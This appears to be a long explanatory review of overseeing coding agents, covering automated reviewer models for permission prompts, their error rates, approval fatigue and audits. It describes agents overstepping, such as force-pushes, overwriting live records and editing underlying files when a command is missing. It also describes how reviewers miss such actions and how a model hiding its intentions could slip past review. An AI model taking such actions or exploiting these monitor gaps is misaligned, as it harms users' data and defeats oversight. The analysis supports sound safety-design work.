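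Even an agent that reports its assumptions may leave out important ones. On 40 small programming tasks, Fang and colleagues' plugin combined Claude Code's own report with an independent review of the code. Of the 262 decisions the plugin listed, 116 came only from the review. Claude Code's own reports were also hard to act on. Without the plugin, only 3% of the decisions in these reports included an explanation of what the request had left open, what the agent had done and what it could have done instead. With the plugin, 46% did. A language model identified and graded these decisions, and some of them may not matter to a developer.

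Recording an assumption doesn't reliably lead an agent to ask about it, either. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) studied agents that turn written briefs into engineering designs. Letting the main agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but also produced 45 questions on briefs that were already complete. Restricting it to questions about items it had marked as assumed eliminated the unnecessary questions, but also lost three correct results because the agent didn't ask about items it had marked.

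Asking about every assumption would also be impractical. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of people supervising web-browsing agents, found that many assumptions arise at points nobody can predict when planning the task. According to the paper, asking about each one would probably overburden users. It calls for ways to make people aware of the assumptions that don't justify an interruption.

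For the shop, the agent may only need to state the rounding rule if it can change the rule in a minute and no refund reaches the bank before sign-off. It has a better reason to ask for the missing start date for correcting past refunds, because it might otherwise recalculate years of orders unnecessarily.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

HiL-Bench is designed to make guessing fail. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if the models they used for screening solved it at most 5% of the time without asking. They also rejected gaps that a sensible default would fill, such as how often a program should retry a failed connection. This makes it easy to tell whether an agent asked or got lucky, but it exaggerates how much ordinary tasks depend on asking. An agent choosing at random among the three rounding rules would be right a third of the time, and knowing what shops usually do would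 improve those odds. HiL-Bench is therefore better for comparing how well agents notice gaps than for deciding how often they should interrupt someone.

Its scoring also discourages bundling questions, because a question that covers two gaps counts towards only one. The ask_human tool rejects broad questions. But a real owner would happily answer two related questions in one message, and might answer a vague one with the fact the agent needed.

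In other ways, simulated users are too helpful. They reply at once and know the answer, whereas the user in Liu and colleagues' payment example did not know that customers would be charged twice. Simulated users also make mistakes that researchers have to correct. In SWE-Clar, a second model checked each of the simulated client's 4,418 replies before the agent saw it and sent 561 back for revision, about 300 of which were wrong. A real client's replies are not checked this way, so SWE-Clar may overstate how much the answers would help.

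Realistic wording is easier to achieve than realistic behaviour. For *ClarEval* (2026), Li, Wu and Chang had a language model rewrite clear programming problems to make them vague, and experts rated the results almost as natural as real questions from a programmers' forum (4.12 versus 4.25 out of 5). But their simulated user followed a fixed script. Song and colleagues point out that agents behave quite differently when users withhold information or grow impatient, so they based their simulated users' writing styles and reactions on records of real conversations.

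Waiting time is missing from Ask-F1 altogether, so a useful question costs nothing under that score, however long the work stops.

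## Replacing permission prompts with automated review

After the owner has settled the rounding rule, the agent will still stop for permission prompts. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor offered systems in which a reviewer model, a separate model call that judges the agent's actions, answers most of these prompts in the owner's place. The owner gets involved only when the agent can't find an acceptable way to continue.

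### One action through the layers

Suppose the owner has chosen to round the running total. The agent opens the refund code and searches the project for other copies of the formula. Both steps are on a list of actions that are always allowed, because reading changes nothing. The agent then edits the two files that contain the formula without asking for approval, since the owner can inspect and undo the edits later. Next it runs the tests, also without approval, in a sandbox, where its actions can't affect anything outside.

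To test the new rule on past orders, the agent now writes a command that would recalculate last year's refunds in the shop's live database. The sandbox has no connection to that database, so the request goes to the reviewer model. The reviewer refuses the command and explains that the owner asked for a fix to the rounding but never mentioned old records, and that overwriting them would be hard to reverse.

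The agent receives the refusal as text, like an error message, so it can respond. It runs the same recalculation on a test copy of the shop inside the sandbox and gets the information it needed, and the owner never sees a prompt. If the agent had kept proposing changes to the live database, a counter would have stopped it after a few refusals and brought in the owner.

The three products arrange these layers differently. In Codex, the sandbox is the main boundary, and the reviewer checks only actions that need to go outside it. In Claude Code, the sandbox is a separate setting, and the reviewer checks most shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) whether or not the sandbox is on.

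### Claude Code's two-stage classifier

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a reviewer model that the company calls a classifier. Auto mode has since become the default mode in the terminal.

Auto mode applies the user's own rules first, so if the owner has allowed the shop's test command, it runs without review. But auto mode sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every command beginning with "python", because a Python script can do almost anything. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had that rule. Reading files and editing the project also skip the classifier, apart from a few protected files. The classifier therefore reviews mostly shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project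 folder.

The classifier judges these actions in two stages. The first gives only a yes or no, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass run at once, while flagged ones go to a second stage, which reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning adds little delay.

Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions, but deliberately withholds the agent's explanations and the results of its actions. An agent trying to finish a task can write a convincing argument that the owner has already agreed to something, and Anthropic wants the classifier to judge the action without that argument. Anthropic withholds the results because a web page or file might contain text that misleads the classifier.

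Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. When the classifier was also given the agent's messages and results, it became worse at recognising overreach. When it was given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked others that the user had plainly requested. The chosen version can't check where the agent got a name the user never mentioned. If the agent proposes to delete "job abc123", for example, it may have found that name in a list or made it up.

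Later versions give the classifier some context back. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it also sees the project's standing instructions. When a command could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code first checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result. The classifier is now meant never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even at the user's request.

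After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Approving the next prompt switches auto mode back on. An agent running overnight may have nobody to prompt. In March, reaching the limit ended such a run, but now the agent skips the refused action and continues with the rest of its work.

### Codex: 10,000 actions and three interruptions

In its default mode, OpenAI's Codex can read files, edit a specified folder and run local commands inside its sandbox. Anything else, including most network access, needs approval. Auto-review sends these approval requests to a second agent instead of a person, without changing the sandbox's limits.

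Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Refused, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |
| Total | 10,000 |

Only three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox interrupted someone, whereas all of them would have without Auto-review. The proportions depend on the work and on how the user sets up the sandbox, so another company could see very different numbers. The sandbox itself keeps 93% of actions from reaching either the reviewer or the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for the feature, recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits first if too many routine actions need review.

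OpenAI's reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's. It gets the results of earlier actions and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing them, so it could check where "job abc123" came from. However, it is exposed to the same possibly misleading text as the agent.

When the reviewer refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason and tells it not to reach the same result by a workaround. The agent must then find a materially safer way or ask the user. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer reviews it again and may still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

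### Cursor: reading the script before judging it

Cursor uses a small model as its reviewer because the agent has to wait for every verdict. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that models which reasoned less were not always faster, since a model that struggled with a case could spend longer on it and still decide badly. The reviewer can open and search files, which helps with a command such as "python script.py", where everything that matters is inside the script.

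Gomes and McPeak also ran the same cases repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed an action six times and blocked it four, they usually found that the written policy was too vague, and tightened it. A single run would have counted that case as either a success or a failure and hidden the problem.

Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it judges, and about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. Codex refuses about 1% of reviewed actions in OpenAI's snapshot. The difference doesn't show that Cursor's reviewer is stricter, because the two products have different sandboxes and allowed lists, so different actions reach review. The 7% also can't be compared with OpenAI's three interruptions in 10,000, because it counts chats, each of which can contain many actions.

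### Error rates and where they come from

A low refusal rate is good news only if the reviewer still stops the dangerous actions. Cursor tested its reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work, along with invented dangerous cases, but published no miss rate. Anthropic and OpenAI did publish some figures:

| Measure | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false alarms (March) | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 0.4% |
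| Claude Code, misses (March) | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Claude Code, misses (August) | Plainly dangerous commands placed in 1,053 paid testers' sessions | 11% |
| Codex, refusals of requests a person had approved | Real requests from OpenAI's internal use | 0.9% |
| Codex, misses | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% |

OpenAI reports the last figure as 90.3% of cases caught. The two companies tested different kinds of cases, so the figures don't show that Codex misses about half as many dangerous actions as Claude Code. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In such cases the agent is usually trying to help, and the action looks like reasonable problem-solving taken too far. OpenAI's cases were synthetic and may have been easier or harder.

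The 17% corresponds to about nine misses, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The set also leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be the kind a reviewer model is most likely to miss.

The fall from 17% to 11% doesn't show how much auto mode improved between March and August, because a plainly dangerous command is easier to recognise than a plausible one. On a third set, of synthetic attacks, misses fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, but Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in real use.

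The false-alarm figures differ more subtly. OpenAI counted how often the reviewer refused something a person had approved, but the refusal may have been right if that person had clicked "yes" without looking.

### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

Neither company reports how many of an agent's actions are dangerous, and without that number the error rates don't reveal how much harm gets through. Assume that 10 in every 10,000 actions reaching Claude Code's classifier are dangerous. With the March error rates, the results would be:

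| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions that run | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 849 | 40 |

With both stages, the reviewer allows about two dangerous actions and refuses about 40 harmless ones. Harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to 1, so five out of six refusals are mistakes even though the false-alarm rate is only 0.4%. An owner who looked through the refusals would mostly see excessive caution and might be tempted to loosen the rules.

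The second stage saves about 809 false alarms and lets through roughly one more dangerous action. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a false alarm costs. If each one interrupted the owner at a cost of €1, the second stage would be worthwhile as long as a dangerous action cost less than about €780. If the agent recovered by itself and lost only ten cents' worth of time, the limit would drop to about €78, and the stricter filter would be better for many shops. Refusing with a reason therefore spares the owner a prompt and also lowers the cost of using a stricter filter.

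However, the limit of 20 refusals restricts that caution. False alarms alone would bring the prompts back after about 235 reviewed actions with only the first stage, or about 5,000 with both stages.

By the same numbers, about 1 in 5,900 of the actions that pass the classifier would be dangerous. If a prompt costs €1, showing one for each of these actions is worthwhile only if a dangerous action costs more than about €5,900, assuming the owner catches every one. Recalculating the wrong refunds would probably cost this shop less, but losing its customer database could easily cost more. Because risk is concentrated in a few kinds of action, the owner can add a rule that forces a prompt for commands that deploy the shop or touch the live database, and leave the rest to the classifier.

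If 100 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous instead of 10, about 17 would pass, so the same reviewer lets through many more dangerous actions when the agent is careless.

### Taking a vague remark as consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent proposes a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier labels the force-push destructive but allows it because the user's request seems related. Sometimes the classifier mistakes an earlier approval of a similar action for consent.

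In the shop, the owner might remark, "Those old refunds are a mess too." That could be a complaint, a hint for next week or an instruction. A reviewer that treats it as an instruction will allow the agent to overwrite last year's records. The classifier is already instructed to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. Anthropic tried further changes to the wording but found none whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

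An independent test of this weakness, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not, such as cancelling "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The researchers judged whether each of the 253 changes that Claude Code tried to make was safe. An early version of auto mode let through 81.0% of the unsafe ones. Some of these never reached the classifier, but it passed 70.3% of the unsafe actions that did reach it and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

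As Ji and colleagues point out, these rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, whereas the 52 real cases came from ordinary work. The test does suggest that auto mode is least reliable when a request leaves the agent the most to interpret. Higher stakes made the classifier more cautious but not more accurate overall. When the action affected shared or production systems, misses fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but false alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%.

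Anthropic has since set a stricter standard for consent. The user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless it also names the branch (line of development) the agent may overwrite. Each approval normally covers one action. For the shop, "yes, overwrite the 2025 refunds in the live database" would be clear enough to count as consent, but the remark about a mess should not count. There is no published miss rate to show how well the classifier applies this standard.

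When an agent hands part of a task to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in it appears to have the user's authority, even anything the user did not approve. Claude Code therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

A prohibition can also be lost when a conversation gets long. If the owner writes "don't touch the live database until I've looked", the classifier should block any attempt to touch it before then. But the classifier relies on rereading the conversation each time, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to fit the model's limits, which may remove that sentence. Anthropic advises people who need a firm guarantee to write a rule that blocks the action outright.

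### Harm that the command doesn't show

Even a reviewer that judged consent perfectly could approve a harmful command if the command's text doesn't show the harm. Claude Code's classifier can judge a script the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text is part of the agent's actions, but it can't read a script that was already in the project. An existing script called "tidy-orders", for example, might remove duplicates or delete every order older than a year.

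In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared auto mode with having no approval step. On 682 tasks where an ordinary request could lead to harm, 14.8% ended in harm with auto mode and 19.7% with no approval step. On another 102 tasks, in which a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, the rates were 62.7% and 71.6%. Neither the agent nor the classifier was an Anthropic model, and the runs without approval used a different harness, so these results are better evidence about the design than about the product people use.

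Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding on it. It saves a copy of the sandbox, runs the command with the network off, and gives the reviewer a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the copy and tells the agent why. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper, using the same models, reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

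The report also reduced false alarms. Each destructive task had a counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The reviewer used in Caper blocked 61.8% of these harmless tasks without the report, because it had to guess what the tool would do, and 1.0% with it. A typical decision took about three seconds either way.

Caper can't undo anything that happens outside the sandbox, so it couldn't safely try a command on the shop's live database. It could run the command on a copy and report that 4,000 old refunds had changed, which is what the owner would want to know.

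Another gap is that Claude Code lets nearly all edits to project files through without review. Anthropic's reason is that people can inspect and reverse them later, which in effect leaves them to sign-off. That works for the refund formula, which affects nobody until the owner accepts it, but not if the shop keeps its list of pending refunds in the same folder and pays refunds from that list. Ji and colleagues built some of their tasks this way. When the usual command for a job was missing, the agent often edited the underlying file instead, and 51 of the 115 unsafe actions that got through were such edits.

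### What the developers do not guarantee

Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who reads every prompt carefully. It describes the mode as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for most individual and team plans in August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. Its documentation states that auto mode "does not guarantee safety".

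Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security. They add that it doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look innocent or do the damage inside the sandbox, where nothing is reviewed. Gomes and McPeak say Cursor's version is still early and expect their understanding of it to change.

None of the three reviewers has a reason to stop a wrong rounding rule either, because the edit is reversible and clearly part of "fix the rounding". Auto mode may make this error more likely, because it encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions depend on them. An owner who turns it on to avoid permission prompts may therefore also get fewer questions and find more of the agent's guesses in the finished work.

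## How reviewers' attention falls as requests multiply

An owner who distrusts the automated reviewer can turn it off and answer every permission prompt, but this is safer only if the owner judges the prompts well. A test with 1,053 people suggests that many would not.

### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published the test in August 2026, when it announced the switch to auto mode as the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text had been changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

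The testers refused the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands in 937 sessions, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
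| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), less than one percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the two checks tended to miss the same commands.

Testers also did worse later in a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue is the natural explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve things from the start.

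Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, the drop is only 12 percentage points. Testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so showing people fewer prompts would not prevent most of the misses.

### How far the result applies to other reviewers

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports the change it was announcing. The testers were also paid to work in a disposable environment, so they had less reason to read a deletion command than a shop owner whose customer records are at stake. However, people who know they are being evaluated might take more care than usual.

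The test covered only plainly dangerous commands. It gives no false-alarm rate for the testers and doesn't show how well people judge a command that goes slightly beyond what they asked for. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the owner would catch a wrong rounding rule at sign-off.

Two independent studies found higher catch rates under different conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Their decisions depended heavily on the action. An unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight was approved by 88.2% of them, while 20.6% approved a public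 post that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may have been reasonable, since a traveller might welcome the phone call.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds "report.csv" from the full invoice records, then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, but the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

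Eighty volunteers, 20 for each version of the prompt, judged 12 requests each, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
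| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The difference between the last two rows could be chance, but the improvement over the short description is large. Twelve decisions are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so many of the errors in the first row probably came from missing information rather than fatigue. Better prompts also take longer to read, so in half an hour a reviewer could get through about 110 short descriptions or 54 prompts that show the consequence.

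Real prompts often don't show how a command will affect the user's files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Bad requests were also far more common in both independent studies than in ordinary work. They made up 39% of the actions in Yan's simulated day and half of the requests in the study by Hossain and colleagues. People who often see bad requests have more reason to look for them.

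### What the 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but even with the testers' low catch rate, this doesn't prove that they are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous command and nothing else approves 99.9% of prompts, and one who catches only 13.6% of dangerous commands approves 99.99%. Users must then have other reasons for most of the 3% they refuse, such as the agent heading in the wrong direction.

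The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are willing to push back, though some of those rejections may be requests for a revision. To find out whether people judge plans better than prompts, a researcher would have to put known errors into both and count how many errors people caught in each.

Approval is also weak evidence of what people want. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a tool shouldn't assume that the user wants the same decision next time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn that training agents on these approvals could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

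Users' settings are better evidence that they want fewer prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code in the terminal had written a rule that allowed any shell command or was nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

### What earlier research found about attention

Psychologists have studied people watching for rare events since the Second World War, when the British Air Force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it made a double jump. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a later study in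 which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of a monotonous task.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline in vigilance, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. A banner telling the owner to "review carefully" may therefore do little.

Researchers still disagree about why attention falls. People may become less able to tell signals from non-signals, demand more evidence before reporting a signal, or stop looking. Approving prompts differs from watching a clock because the owner has to respond to every prompt and is usually trying to get other work done.

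Baggage and cancer screening are somewhat closer, since the screener has to decide about every case. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage task in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1% of bags instead of 50%. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, experts reading breast scans missed cancers when 1% of the cases in a set had cancer, but found the same cancers when half did.

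This gives designers a reason besides saving time to filter out routine prompts. In the earlier example of 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, about one in six actions that Claude Code's classifier blocked was dangerous. The research on screening suggests that an owner who reviewed only the blocked actions would miss a smaller share of the dangerous ones than an owner who reviewed everything.

Reliable automation can also make people less watchful. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults do two flight tasks by hand while supervising an automatic system that corrected faults in four gauges. The system caught a constant share of the faults, either 56% or 87.5%, for half of the participants, and alternated between those levels every ten minutes for the rest. Participants with the changing system soon caught more than 80% of the faults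 it missed, while detection stayed low among those with the constant system. Detection did not differ significantly between the two constant levels, so consistency seems to have mattered more than how many faults the system caught. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, a later report with 40 participants, found that the gap between the constant and changing groups appeared after about 20 minutes.

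A coding agent whose commands look much the same all day may encourage this kind of complacency. Deliberately making the agent less consistent would be a poor remedy, though, because the owner would have to deal with the extra mistakes.

Computer users have long ignored warnings too. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app, and that people habitually accepted consent messages that looked like familiar ones. How well a warning worked depended heavily on its design.

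Fewer prompts don't always make people decide more carefully. In one of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 11 legitimate actions, so people saw ten prompts instead of 18. These people blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than people who saw all 18. Another group wrote its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and saw 10.9 prompts on average. They approved 66.8% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

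### A model of limited capacity

If each request uses up some attention, a system can become less safe by asking more often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simple formula for r, the chance that a reviewer stops a dangerous action:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

The load is the number of requests the reviewer has received so far, and C is the number they can handle before their attention begins to fall. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request. The 35th is 10 over capacity, so r is 1 − 0.02 × 10, or 0.8. The 60th is 35 over, so r is 0.3. From the 65th request onward, r stays at its minimum of 0.2.

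Suppose the shop's agent takes 100 actions in a day, of which 10 are dangerous. An automated check gives each action a risk score and shows the owner only those above a cutoff, in the order they arise. The scores are useful but imperfect, so the 25 riskiest actions include six of the dangerous ones and the 50 riskiest include nine. The formula then gives these averages:

| Actions shown to the owner | Dangerous actions never shown | Dangerous actions approved by mistake | Total that get through |
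|---|---|---|---|
| 25 riskiest | 4 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 50 riskiest | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| All 100 | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

An owner who reviews all 100 actions might catch the one dangerous action that the 50-action cutoff leaves out. But reviewing the 49 extra harmless actions tires the owner, who then misses about three more of the other dangerous actions. Letting half the actions run without asking the owner therefore halves the number of dangerous ones that get through.

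Turan ran a similar calculation on 125 actions scored by a language model. With a capacity of 25, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions. The reviewer then missed 42% of the dangerous ones, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best share to review was 72%, and 22% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

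These results come from a simulation in which Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of fitting it to real reviewers' decisions. Turan points out that the result follows directly from that assumption. The 125 actions were also unusually difficult. Turan labelled 83 of them as needing approval or a block, a far higher share than in everyday work.

Turan's formula leaves out two effects that could matter. It builds on *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), whose model has people improve during a warm-up period before they tire, but it includes no warm-up. It also doesn't account for breaks restoring the reviewer's attention, although breaks helped in the vigilance experiments.

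The most doubtful assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything. If the owner performed like Anthropic's testers, who caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, about 8.9 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through with all 100 prompts shown, and 8.5 with only the riskiest 50. Asking less would then help only slightly, and improving what a fresh reviewer catches would help much more.

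### Choosing what deserves a look

The benefit of showing the owner an action is roughly the chance that it is bad, times the chance that the owner notices, times the loss this prevents. Suppose a deployment command has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost €2,000. If the owner catches 40% of such mistakes, showing the command is worth 0.02 × 0.4 × €2,000, or €16. An edit to a project file might be wrong 5% of the time, but undoing it costs only €40, so at the same catch rate showing it is worth €0.80. If each prompt takes €1 of the owner's time, only the deployment command is worth showing. The comparison should also count against each prompt the attention it takes away from later ones.

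The owner may not know which actions are hard to undo, and *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action can be reversed. Mitchell and colleagues propose that the agent offer several options for a consequential step, because a single recommendation encourages people to approve it without thinking.

The quality of the ranking can matter as much as the quality of the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. Presumably the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

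Actions that can wait can be sent to the owner in batches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. The owner is interrupted once and can see how the changes fit together, which might reveal a problem, like the one with the invoice file, that isn't visible in any single step.

A batch can also put the riskiest items first. In the capacity example, an owner who reviewed all 100 actions in order of risk would let through about 1.5 dangerous ones, compared with 4.4 in random order. Reviewing everything is then better than stopping at 50, because the low-risk items come last and can't tire the owner before the important ones. This ordering works for file edits that take effect only after sign-off, but not for a command the agent must run before it can continue.

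### Planting known errors

A designer can measure a reviewer's attention by inserting errors in known places, as Anthropic did with its testers. Airports do this routinely. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, required in many countries, that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was artificial, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

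For the shop, the harness could occasionally add a wrong refund amount to a finished change and record whether the owner objects. It would have to remove the planted error before the change took effect, whatever the owner decided. If the owner caught 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate would be 40%, though with so few errors the true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. This rate is d in the ask-or-proceed formula, and most owners would otherwise have to guess it.

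Planted errors may also help reviewers detect real ones. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters among similar shapes. In an experiment with 32 students, adding targets with feedback raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant rise in false alarms. But when all the planted targets were one letter, students got no better at finding the other. Planting arithmetic slips in the refund code might therefore help the owner spot arithmetic slips but not a wrong rounding rule.

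Other results are less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people screen each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempted remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and these also increased false alarms. Any extra alertness may also be brief. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

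Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break, a different task or retraining when they miss a planted error. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge staff, and that reviewers may learn to look for the planted errors instead of the real ones. Their position paper does not test these measures on people who supervise agents.

### Random audits

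Random audits, suggested earlier as a test of an agent's self-review, can also reveal mistakes in the risk ranking. If a share f of the outputs is bad and the auditor notices a bad one with probability d, each audited output has a probability of fd of revealing a problem. The chance of finding at least one bad output among n audits is

1 − (1 − fd)^n

Suppose 2% of the agent's outputs are bad:

| Chance that the auditor notices a bad output (d) | Chance of finding at least one in 100 audits | Audits needed for an 87% chance |
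|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | 100 |
| 40% | 55% | About 250 |
| 13.6% | 24% | About 740 |

The bottom row uses the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. An auditor who isn't interrupted during other work would probably do better, but the table shows how much an audit depends on careful reading. Reading 100 outputs carefully is more informative than skimming 250 if skimming cuts the catch rate below 40%.

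A clean audit also provides less assurance when the auditor misses bad outputs. If a perfect auditor finds nothing wrong in 100 outputs, the owner can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of all outputs are bad. If the auditor notices only 40% of bad outputs, that limit rises to about 7%.

The formula assumes the sample is random and the auditor is equally likely to notice every bad output. An owner who picks whatever looks suspicious may find more errors but can't use them to estimate the overall error rate. A type of error the auditor never recognises won't show up however large the sample is. The audit also comes too late to stop a wrong payment, so it suits work the owner can still correct.

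Planted errors make audit results easier to interpret. If the owner finds four bad outputs in 500 audits (0.8%) and catches 40% of planted errors of the same kind, the best estimate is that 2% of outputs are bad.

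## What people catch and miss when they approve finished work

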